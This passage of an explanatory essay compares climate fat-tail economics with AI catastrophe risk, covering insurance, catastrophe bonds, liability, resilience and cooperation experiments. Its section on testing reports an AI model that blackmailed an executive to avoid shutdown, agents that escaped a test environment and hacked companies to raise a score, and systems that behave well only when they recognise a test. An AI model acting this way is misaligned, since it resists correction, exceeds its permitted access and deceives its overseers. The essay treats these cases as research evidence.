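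Limits measured in time avoid the problem because anyone can count days. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Fourteen days is about an eighth of METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. The wait is also the same whether the new model is slightly better than the last or far more dangerous.

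## Can the world insure against AI catastrophe?

Emission cuts make severe warming less likely, but nobody receives a payment if it happens anyway. Climate advocates often call these cuts insurance, and Weitzman illustrated his own case with a homeowner deciding whether to buy fire insurance. A fire insurer, however, doesn't prevent fires; it collects small payments from many households and makes large ones to the few whose homes burn.

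### Insurance, self-insurance and self-protection

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished market insurance from two kinds of precaution people can take themselves. Self-insurance reduces the size of a loss, as sprinklers do in a fire, and self-protection reduces its probability, as safer wiring does.

Suppose a household consumes 100 and has a 10 percent chance of a fire that would cost it 50. It can buy full insurance for 5, sprinklers for 3 or new wiring for 3. Average consumption is 95 in every row of the table, so the choices differ only in risk. The last column gives the certain consumption that the household would value as much as the option in that row if η is 2.

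| Choice | Chance of fire | Consumption without a fire | Consumption after a fire | Equivalent certain consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 100 | 50 | 90.9 |
| Market insurance | 10% | 95 | 95 | 95.0 |
| Self-insurance (sprinklers) | 10% | 97 | 77 | 94.5 |
| Self-protection (wiring) | 4% | 97 | 47 | 93.0 |

The wiring is worth buying, but a household that buys it and has a fire anyway ends up poorer than if it had done nothing. Emission cuts mostly resemble the wiring. They also resemble sprinklers because they reduce warming incrementally, but adaptation, such as building sea walls, is the clearer climate equivalent of sprinklers. Most AI safety policy, including testing, capability limits and pauses, is self-protection, like the wiring.

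### Do more risk-averse people buy more protection?

The insurance analogy suggests that a society that fears disaster more should spend more on preventing one. Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, showed that this is true of self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, but not always of self-protection, which reduces its probability. People pay for self-protection whether or not it works, and if it fails they have less money when they need it most.

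The table shows the most a household would pay for a cut of one or ten percentage points in the probability of a disaster that reduces its consumption from 100 to 10.

| Cut in probability | η = 0 (indifferent to risk) | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 1% | 0.9 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| From 50% to 40% | 9.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 |

Risk aversion raises the payment when disaster is unlikely but lowers it when disaster is as likely as not. In *Self‐Insurance, Self‐Protection, and Saving*, Hofmann reports that even when people can also save, the more risk-averse choose more self-protection only if the probability of loss is small enough.

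Extinction differs from other catastrophes because no one would survive to need the money spent trying to prevent it. But higher risk aversion can still reduce that spending, as it does in Weitzman's formula for willingness to pay. Risk aversion alone therefore doesn't justify spending more on AI safety.

### Losses that nobody can share

Human extinction would leave no insurer to pay a claim and nobody to make one. Money is an imperfect remedy even for smaller irreplaceable losses. Cook and Graham found that a rational person typically does not fully insure irreplaceable things, because the payment cannot buy them back.

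Insurance also fails when a survivable loss hits everyone at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing $100 million to an AI failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $1 billion, and $2.1 billion would cover all claims in more than 999 years out of 1,000. If every company relies on the same model and they all fail together, the expected annual cost is the same, but the insurer needs $100 billion in the year they fail.

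Many companies rely on the same few models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80 percent of the market for models that businesses access through an interface. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that this concentration is the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI. They quote Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb one customer's very large loss but could not readily price a model provider's mistake that hits many customers.

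### The market in 2025 and 2026

Insurers already cover many ordinary AI losses, often unintentionally. A policy for cyberattacks or professional negligence may cover a loss caused by AI because its wording never mentions AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is this "silent coverage", for which they charge nothing extra. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so far.

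Some insurers are now trying to withdraw this cover. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked US state regulators to let them exclude AI damage from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff said in April that most insurers had not excluded AI (Wolff 2026, *Managing AI Risks*). Both accounts can be true, because insurers don't have to use an exclusion that regulators have approved. Wolff added that insurers had not yet had many AI claims, so their attitude could change after a few expensive ones.

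Other companies sell policies specifically for AI, covering invented answers, data leaks or a decline in a model's performance. Their limits reach about $50 million. Leung and colleagues warn that their comparison relies on what insurers advertise, and that the contracts may cover less.

Missing data makes all these policies hard to price. Wolff contrasts AI with self-driving cars, whose crashes almost always produce insurance claims that analysts can study. Companies often hide software failures, and investigators may not be able to tell whether a criminal used AI to write malware. Rare catastrophes would leave too few claims to study even if everyone reported them.

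The largest developers cannot buy as much cover as they want. Semafor reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cover of at most $300 million for emerging AI risks, though sources disputed the figure. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) says some developers have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. The industry calls this self-insuring, but Ehrlich and Becker use "self-insurance" to mean reducing the size of the harm, which a reserve fund does not do.

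Anthropic has already had to use some of its own money to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In its October IPO filing, the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, estimates that private insurers could, with difficulty, cover a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars. It expects governments to provide most of the cover above that amount.

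### Catastrophe bonds

Investors in financial markets have far more money than insurers do. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes using some of that money through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes.

An AI developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell bonds to investors. The entity would keep the investors' money in safe assets, and each year the developer would pay them a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a catastrophe met the conditions in the contract, the entity would use some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that amount. Otherwise, they would get their money back when the bond matured.

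The contract has to define what triggers payment. A court award would be accurate but might take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow a faster payment but might not correspond to real harm. Basing payment on total AI losses across the industry would avoid disputes about which company was responsible, but would give each developer less reason to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, so that a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it.

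They guess that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year. Investors want more than the average loss to take on such an uncertain risk, so Reti and Weil add four to six times that amount:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would pay for only a twentieth of a $100 billion disaster.

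The bonds are also meant to make developers more careful. As the blog Healthcare Economist explains, Ehrlich and Becker showed that insurance can encourage people to take precautions if doing so lowers their premium, but discourages them if the insurer cannot observe the precautions. In the household example, new wiring lowers the fair premium from 5 to 2, a saving equal to the cost of the wiring. If the insurer charges 5 regardless, an insured household gains nothing from the wiring. Reti and Weil would therefore tie each developer's coupon to an independent index of its safety practices.

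The incentive would be weak at the size they propose. A developer that halved its expected loss would halve its coupon and save $5 million a year, while by their own account leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. The disclosure and outside audits that investors would demand might matter more than the saving.

Some readers objected that the proposal's triggers are harder to define than it suggests. For example, an AI system might control money held in a person's name, or several developers' systems might act together. Another reader thought the worst catastrophes would leave no courts or industry to settle a claim. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that someone would still have to assess the risk at great expense, because developers know much more about their models than investors do. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent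 of cover in the cyber market.

Reti and Weil also hope that bond prices would show how dangerous investors think AI is. They say that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they did not understand the contract, or because a disaster would also cause AI shares to fall. Prices would not reflect the risk of extinction in any case, since an investor who expects everyone to die has no reason to care whether she gets her money back.

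### Liability beyond a company's assets

Liability deters a developer only up to the value of what it owns, even when people survive to sue. Suppose a company worth $100 billion releases a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 million.

The punitive damages that Weil proposes for near misses could make up the difference. If the release also has a 1 percent chance of causing a near miss, damages of $99 billion would make the company face the full expected harm, but they would take almost everything it owns. The remedy therefore works here only if near misses are at least about 100 times as likely as the disaster. If they were rarer, the company could not pay enough even by going bankrupt. Friedman (2025) instead proposes holding AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage,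 which would give them a reason to monitor one another.

Nuclear power offers a precedent for combining private insurance, shared liability and government support. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for the rest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits the arrangement with giving insurers and electricity companies the confidence to invest, and reports that it has earned the government modest net revenue.

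AI would be harder to fit into this scheme. If five developers shared a $13 billion layer, each would owe $2.6 billion, and a $100 billion disaster would still leave the government to cover $86.5 billion. AI models would also be harder to inspect, because developers replace them every few months, while engineers can check a reactor against a design that stays much the same for decades.

Governments tend to become the insurer of last resort whether they plan to or not. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which grounded aircraft and halted major building projects until the US government intervened. The government later promised to cover part of any future terrorism losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls this promise a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it encouraged people to take fewer precautions.

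*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes to avoid that problem by making developers pay in advance. The government would promise to cover catastrophic damage and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. The fee for the release in the example would be $1 billion. The probabilities would come from surveys of experts, scored by a method designed to reward honest answers. But honest experts would still give widely differing forecasts, which would produce widely differing fees.

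The government's promise would be worthless in an extinction, but the fee would still discourage risky releases. It would in effect be a tax, which the government could spend on reducing the danger or preparing for a disaster.

### Prevention or resilience?

Resilience is the AI equivalent of climate adaptation. It includes vaccines and protective equipment for a pandemic, power grids that operators can run by hand, and stores of food and spare parts for rebuilding. Most of this is self-insurance, because it makes a disaster less harmful but doesn't prevent it.

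The value of resilience compared with prevention depends on how bad the disaster is and whether anyone survives. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, and society can spend 1 percent of its consumption on one of two programmes. Prevention would cut the probability by a fifth, to 4 percent. Resilience would cut the fall in consumption by a fifth but could not save anyone from extinction. The table gives each programme's gain in expected utility with η = 2 and λ = 100. Paying for either programme lowers expected utility by about 0.010.

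| Effect of the catastrophe | Gain from prevention | Gain from resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption falls by 10% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Consumption falls by 50% | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| Consumption falls by 90% | 0.090 | 0.321 |
| Extinction | 1.000 | 0 |

Resilience does best against a severe disaster that people survive, because it adds consumption when people have least, while prevention does best against extinction. This comparison assumes without evidence that the two programmes are equally effective, and a government would need to estimate their effectiveness for each danger. *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity* warns that countries tend to misallocate resources when they have to protect themselves without an insurance market.

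The case for resilience to engineered pandemics is strong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the direct health losses from Covid-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone. If the chance of another such pandemic were 1 percent a year, defences that reduced its harm by a fifth would be worth $20 billion a year to the country, without accounting for risk aversion. These defences would also work against natural diseases, so they would be valuable even if the danger from AI remained uncertain.

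Resilience also helps against attacks on computers and infrastructure. Anthropic gave operators of critical infrastructure early access to its Mythos model, rather than releasing it publicly, so that they could repair weaknesses before attackers had models with similar abilities. Mozilla used the model to help ship 423 security fixes for its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Such repairs stop some attacks, while backups and manual controls limit the damage from the rest. If many AI agents failed together, the same backups would let hospitals and banks keep working.

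Resilience may even prevent extinction if the danger comes in stages. If a pandemic or an infrastructure collapse kills many people, food stores and working local industries make the survivors more likely to recover. In Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating disruptions, each disruption that society absorbs leaves it less vulnerable to the next.

Resilience helps against an AI system trying to take control, but mainly at the start. Secure computers and close checks on orders for synthetic DNA could deny the system the means to do harm. Stockpiles are of little use once it has control, because it could seize them or stop people from rebuilding. They also wouldn't help if people gradually lost influence as AI replaced them at work, since there might be no sudden shortage to survive and no moment at which recovery could begin.

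## How does AI differ from climate change as a catastrophe problem?

The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI might prove more urgent than climate change. He thought the obvious remedy for warming was to stop burning carbon, but that it was "not at all clear what you should do" about AI (Fortune, 2023). Dahlgren argues in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* that both problems lack political will more than technical solutions.

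Others doubt that AI is an exceptional danger. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society much as earlier technologies did. They accept that AI will probably become ever more capable, but they think people can use audits, limits on access and automatic shut-offs to stop AI systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe. In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan judged that the world still has work to do on catastrophic risks but is on track.

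### A measured cause

Climate scientists can measure the cause of the danger. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* puts carbon dioxide at 427.7 parts per million in 2026, which is 54 percent above the pre-industrial level. If it stayed there, and climate sensitivity is S, the eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone would be

S × log₂(1.54) = 0.62 S.

That is 1.9°C if S is 3°C, and between 1.2 and 3.1°C over the IPCC's very likely range for S.

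No accepted equation links training an AI model to a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers, who also have few disasters to count, break an accident into steps and estimate the probability of each. If a meltdown required both a pump (1 in 1,000) and an independent backup (1 in 100) to fail, its probability would be 1 in 100,000. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method transfers poorly to AI because it assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail, and a general-purpose AI system has too many uses for that. The EU's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define it, and experts have not agreed on what it is.

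This difference supports Weitzman's claim that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst outcomes, but it also makes his mathematics harder to apply. His theorem assumes that people know roughly what kind of process they face and are unsure of its scale, whereas with AI they disagree about what kind of process it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different conclusion from the missing model. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that nobody intended, a "speculative" risk, because the true risk may be zero and research might show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements then settled the question, but until they arrived, that 2 percent chance deserved as much weight as any other. That a risk is speculative in this sense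 is a good reason to fund research, but not to leave the risk out of the calculation.

### Systems that can respond to a test

An AI system might behave well because it detects that it is being tested, which makes a good record less reassuring. Climate scientists don't have this problem, because measuring the climate does not change how it behaves.

Suppose developers think there is a 10 percent chance that a new system is dangerous. A dangerous system would misbehave in 5 percent of the tests that it cannot distinguish from real use, but in none of the tests that it recognises. The table shows what that chance should be after 100 tests without a problem.

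| Share of tests a dangerous system recognises | Chance that the system is dangerous |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07% |
| Half | 0.9% |
| 90% | 6.3% |
| All | 10% |

In Weitzman's terms, a test that the system recognises adds nothing to n.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well at minor ones. A robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would not be given important decisions. This argument works for clumsy systems but not for one that behaves well until it has power. For that case they rely on detecting the deception, which they regard as an engineering problem. Testers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for deception.

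Tests have caught some dangerous behaviour. The economist and politician Andrew Leigh described one case in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). In a simulation by Anthropic, a model working as a company's email agent learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, and most other leading models usually chose blackmail too. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But these cases cannot show how often a model recognises a test and behaves well as a result.

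People who misuse AI can adapt too. Leigh cites a study that found 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which together killed nine people. He thinks the toll was low because the attackers lacked the ability to do more harm. If so, the low toll is weak evidence about how much harm attackers with better tools could do.

### Many emitters and few developers

China produced 29.5 percent of the world's greenhouse gases in 2025, the United States 11.1 percent and India 8.3 percent, according to Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026). If all three stopped emitting, about half of emissions would remain. The most advanced AI, by contrast, comes from a handful of companies that depend on a few suppliers of advanced chips. Governments could inspect all of them, so AI is in principle easier to control than emissions.

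But a single failure may be enough for a catastrophe. Suppose there are five developers, each with an independent 1 percent chance of causing one. The total risk is 4.9 percent, and making four of the developers perfectly safe cuts it to 1 percent. That is a reduction of about 80 percent, the same as the fall in emissions if four of five equal emitters stopped. If each developer instead has a 50 percent chance, the total risk is 97 percent, and making four of them safe still leaves 50 percent. An agreement that leaves out one developer is therefore much less useful if the technology is very dangerous.

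Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can keep powerful AI in a few hands. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and monitoring data centres is becoming less practical as training costs fall. They also warn that concentration is itself dangerous because a flaw in one dominant model affects everything built on it, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Their objection is strongest for abilities that already exist. The newest abilities still appear first at a few companies, and governments have the most control over them before they spread. This supports Weitzman's assumption that early action can make the worst outcomes less likely.

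### Decades or months

A two-year delay in passing a law has very different consequences for climate change and AI. CSIRO projects that atmospheric carbon dioxide will rise by 2.2 parts per million in 2026. Two years at that rate would add about 0.04°C to eventual warming if climate sensitivity is 3°C. Over the same two years, METR's time horizon for AI models would grow about a hundredfold at its recent pace. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, warns that people working on AI safety may have less time to learn.

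Harm that comes sooner strengthens the case for early precaution and makes the discount rate less important. But one of Weitzman's reasons for acting early is that carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and that reason does not apply to AI. Training runs leave nothing similar behind except the models that companies have already built, so a late halt to AI development could still work if it came before the disaster.

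Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold slowly, because organisations take a long time to adopt a new technology for consequential tasks. They wrote in 2025 that they had seen no examples of rapid adoption for such tasks. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both this and their view that progress in AI has strict speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that some of their predictions in these two areas have already failed or soon will.

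Slow adoption would limit harm from everyday use, but it gives little protection against accidents during development. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, so the break-in did not depend on customers adopting them.

### Help with safety and with capability

More capable AI can help make AI safer, whereas a hotter planet doesn't help people build wind farms. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Google has added language models to the tools it uses to find bugs in open-source software, and that AI can improve the screening of dangerous DNA sequences. They argue that restricting AI could backfire by depriving defenders of such tools.

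AI also speeds up its own development. Axios reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

In Leigh's model, the risk of extinction rises with dangerous capability and falls with defensive capacity. If, for example, the risk depends on the ratio of capability to defence, and capability doubles each year while defence grows by 50 percent, the ratio rises by a third each year. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, capability quadruples each year, defence grows by 125 percent, and the ratio rises by 78 percent. If AI doubles the speed of defensive research alone, the ratio falls by 11 percent. AI assistance therefore improves the balance only if enough of it goes to safety.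 Leigh expects markets to favour capability, because companies keep the profits from it while the benefits of safety go to everyone.

Self-improvement could fatten the tail of AI progress, just as feedbacks fatten the tail of climate sensitivity. If each unit of progress lets AI add a further fraction f, the same formula applies, and total progress is 1/(1 − f) times what people would achieve alone. Modest uncertainty about f therefore becomes large uncertainty about the speed of progress. Shortages of chips or data could keep f low, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to increase gradually. A fat tail in progress would matter for Weitzman's argument only if harm rose with progress.

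### Shared costs and lost advantages

A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with the world, so each country is tempted to let others cut instead. AI safety has the same problem, but a country that slows down may also let a rival gain military or economic power. According to Axios, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that America could not pause because China would not, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

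AI companies face similar pressure. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading developers signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

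Narayanan and Kapoor answer that races to cut corners on safety are an old problem with a known solution. Such races occurred in meatpacking, steamboats and aviation, and ended when regulation made companies bear the cost of their accidents. They see little reason for a race between countries, because most accidents harm people in the country that allowed them. This is convincing for ordinary accidents, but it does not cover loss of control, which could harm every country. They also exclude military AI from their analysis.

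### Experiments with a hidden threshold

Rivals would cooperate more easily if they knew exactly where the danger began. Barrett argued in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the threshold is certain and crossing it is harmful enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement", because no country wants to be the one that pushes the world past it.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this idea on 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips to the group, paying €0.10 each for the first ten and €1 each for the rest. Every chip contributed earned each member €0.05. If the group contributed too few, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

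When everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips, groups contributed 151 on average, and eight out of ten avoided the catastrophe. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, they contributed only 77, and none avoided it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. With a threshold of 150 and a loss of anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided the catastrophe.

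The incentives explain these results. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have given 15 chips each, the last player can pay €6 for her 15 chips and avoid losing €15. If the threshold is uncertain and the group has already reached 100, one more expensive chip lowers her chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to her. The chip also earns her €0.05, for a total of €0.20, but it costs €1. She therefore expects to lose money by buying it, even though it is worth €2 to the group.

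In theory, cooperation can last as long as the range of possible thresholds is no wider than

X / (c − b),

where X is the loss, c the cost of an expensive chip and b what the chip earns its buyer. Here the limit is 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five ranges, with ten groups for each.

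| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

For AI, this suggests that negotiators can cooperate despite uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be, which was Weitzman's main concern, but not despite uncertainty about which step would cause it. Better tests might help, but only if they narrow the range of possible thresholds enough, since cutting it from 100 chips to 20 did not help any group avoid catastrophe.

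The formula also gives some grounds for hope, because cooperation can withstand more uncertainty when the potential loss is larger. If each player stood to lose €100, the limit would be 105 chips, and even the widest range in the experiment would allow cooperation. Extinction is a far larger loss relative to the cost of restraint. But a government that sees only a 1 percent chance that a threshold exists would count only 1 percent of the loss, which in the €100 example would lower the limit to about one chip. Agreement that the threshold exists may therefore matter as much as knowing where it is.

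The players were students playing for small sums, and none could gain power over the others. Adding that kind of prize for holding out could break even an agreement with a known threshold. In the first game, the last player is €9.75 better off contributing her 15 chips than contributing nothing, so any prize worth more than €9.75 would lead her to hold out.

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is too uncertain, a treaty needs its own penalties. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that didn't join. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that the protocol had scientific consensus, alternative technologies and financial help for developing countries. Scientists have no comparable consensus about the danger of AI. But members of an AI agreement could refuse to sell advanced chips to nonmembers, as long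 as only a few suppliers can make them.

### How the differences affect the argument

The table shows how each difference affects the use of climate arguments for early precaution against AI.

| Feature | Climate | AI | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Measured gases and tested physics | No accepted model from training to catastrophe | Strengthens doubt about the probabilities, weakens exact calculations |
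| Response to observation | None | Systems and attackers may adapt | Strengthens it, because a good record is weaker evidence |
| Sources | Everyone | A few developers and chip suppliers | Strengthens it while control is possible, but one failure may be enough |
| Speed of harm | Decades | Possibly months | Mostly strengthens it, though a late halt could still work |
| Self-help | None | Speeds up both safety and capability research | Depends on which gains more |
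| Rivalry | Shared cost | Possible advantage to a rival | Weakens the case for acting alone, strengthens the case for enforceable agreements |

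## Did fat-tail arguments change climate policy, and what follows for AI?

Weitzman's argument had its clearest chance to affect policy in the United States, where federal agencies were starting to put a dollar value on carbon emissions, known as the social cost of carbon, when his paper appeared in 2009. An executive order requires agencies to adopt a regulation only if its benefits justify its costs, as far as the law allows. A higher social cost of carbon therefore makes it easier to justify a rule that cuts emissions.

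### The 2010 estimate

The government's first thorough estimate appeared in the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010). The group ran DICE, PAGE and FUND with five scenarios for economic growth and emissions and three discount rates. This produced 45 separate distributions, which the group reduced to four values. For a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2010, measured in 2007 dollars, they were:

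| Discount rate | Statistic | Value per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Average | $4.70 |
| 3% | Average (the central value) | $21.40 |
| 2.5% | Average | $35.10 |
| 3% | 95th percentile | $64.90 |

Concern about the tail affected this exercise in two ways. One was the choice of distribution for climate sensitivity. The group compared four curves with the same median of 3°C and chose the one that Roe and Baker had derived from climate feedbacks. That curve gave a 5 percent chance of a sensitivity above 7.1°C, while the equivalent threshold for the other three was between 5.2 and 6.0°C. But the group assumed that climate sensitivity could not exceed 10°C. Weitzman's Pareto curve gave a 1.4 percent chance that it would.

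The other was the fourth value, the 95th percentile. In the three averages, a 1 percent chance of losing $100 counts the same as a certain loss of $1, in line with federal guidance that analysts should normally assume people are indifferent to risk. The group added the fourth value largely because people might pay more than the average loss to avoid unlikely but severe damage. It cited Weitzman's infinite result and Nordhaus's reply, and concluded that agencies could not properly account for such risks until economists had done more research.

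A 95th percentile is a poor measure of the risk that worried Weitzman, because it does not depend on how bad the worst 5 percent of outcomes are. Suppose that, out of 100 equally likely outcomes, 90 cause damage of $10 a tonne, eight cause $65 and two cause $200. The average is about $18 and the 95th percentile is $65. If the two worst outcomes cause $20,000 instead, the average rises to $414, but the 95th percentile is still $65.

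Combining the models also hid a large disagreement about bad outcomes. The 95th percentile was $113 in PAGE, $58 in DICE, and lower still in FUND, which left out catastrophic damage. The discount rate affected the official numbers more than the tail did, although Weitzman had argued that the tail made the dispute over discounting secondary. Lowering the rate from 5 to 2.5 percent raised the average more than sevenfold, while moving from the average to the 95th percentile at a 3 percent discount rate only tripled the value.

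### Did agencies act on the fourth value?

There is no good evidence that fat-tail arguments changed climate policy. Hahn and Ritz (2014), in *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?*, examined 53 cost-benefit analyses from US regulations issued or proposed between May 2008 and April 2013. In 50 of them, the benefits exceeded the costs even with carbon valued at zero, mainly because the rules also saved energy or reduced other pollution. In the other three, the costs exceeded the benefits even with carbon included. Hahn and Ritz therefore concluded that using the highest official value for carbon would have made little difference.

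The social cost of carbon could still have influenced how strict a rule was. In 12 of the 43 cases with enough detail, including it changed which version of the rule had the highest net benefit. But agencies chose the version with the highest net benefit in only 6 of those 12 cases, compared with 19 of the other 31. Hahn and Ritz also searched the agencies' explanations for their choices and found none that mentioned the social cost of carbon.

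They made a rough estimate of its influence anyway. Agencies chose the top-ranked version 58 percent of the time and each of the others about 11 percent of the time, so reaching the top raised a version's chances by 47 percentage points. Including carbon put a new version at the top in 28 percent of cases, which implies that it changed about 13 percent of decisions (0.47 × 0.28). This is probably too high, because it assumes that agencies chose those versions for their high net benefits. The estimate also uses the agencies' central values for carbon. A value three times as high would probably have changed more of the rankings, but agencies gave no sign of choosing rules on that basis.

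### What happened to the fourth value

The government updated the models in 2013, and all four values rose. The table compares three versions of the estimate for a tonne emitted in 2020. The 2013 figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) web page *Climate Change*.

| Version | Averages at three discount rates | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, in 2007 dollars | $7, $26 and $42 | $81 |
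| 2013, in 2011 dollars | $13, $46 and $68 | $137 |
| 2023, in 2020 dollars | $120, $190 and $340 | None |

In 2017 the first Trump administration replaced these values with much lower ones that counted mainly harm within the United States. The 2010 group had estimated that domestic harm was 7 to 23 percent of the global total, so focusing on domestic harm changed the number more than the fourth value had. The Interagency Working Group on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases (2021) restored the earlier values as a temporary measure under President Biden.

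EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) dropped the fourth value and built risk aversion into the averages instead. EPA ran 10,000 simulations, each with its own path for the climate and the economy, and gave more weight to damage in those where people were poorer. With η = 1.45, a dollar of damage counts 2.7 times as much when people are half as rich. EPA thought this approach still undervalued the risk. Its values of η were roughly between 1 and 1.45, while some researchers think people's actual aversion to risk implies a value between 2 and 10.

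The change followed a principle that Catherine Kling, an outside reviewer, applied to EPA's draft. She objected to deliberately low estimates because a cost-benefit analysis needs people's average willingness to pay, not another point in the distribution. EPA (2023) agreed in its reply that the aim was not to set a bound. The same principle rules out deliberately high figures, such as the 95th percentile.

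The new method is better suited to a fat tail, since losses beyond the 95th percentile now affect the result. But these losses count only if they appear in the simulations. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would be missing from 10,000 random draws about 90 percent of the time. Weitzman had raised this problem in 2009. Much of the increase to $190 came from a lower discount rate rather than from the tail. At a rate of 2.5 percent, the 2023 figure was only $120.

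These values then lost most of their role in federal policy. In 2025 the second Trump administration told agencies to leave climate damage out of their analyses unless the law required it, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*. On 12 February 2026 the government revoked the endangerment finding, its 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten human health, which had legally required the government to regulate them. EPA (2026) announced that it was also eliminating all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, and stressed savings of more than $1.3 trillion. Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026), in *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*, expected several legal challenges.

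### Do temperature targets rest on the tail?

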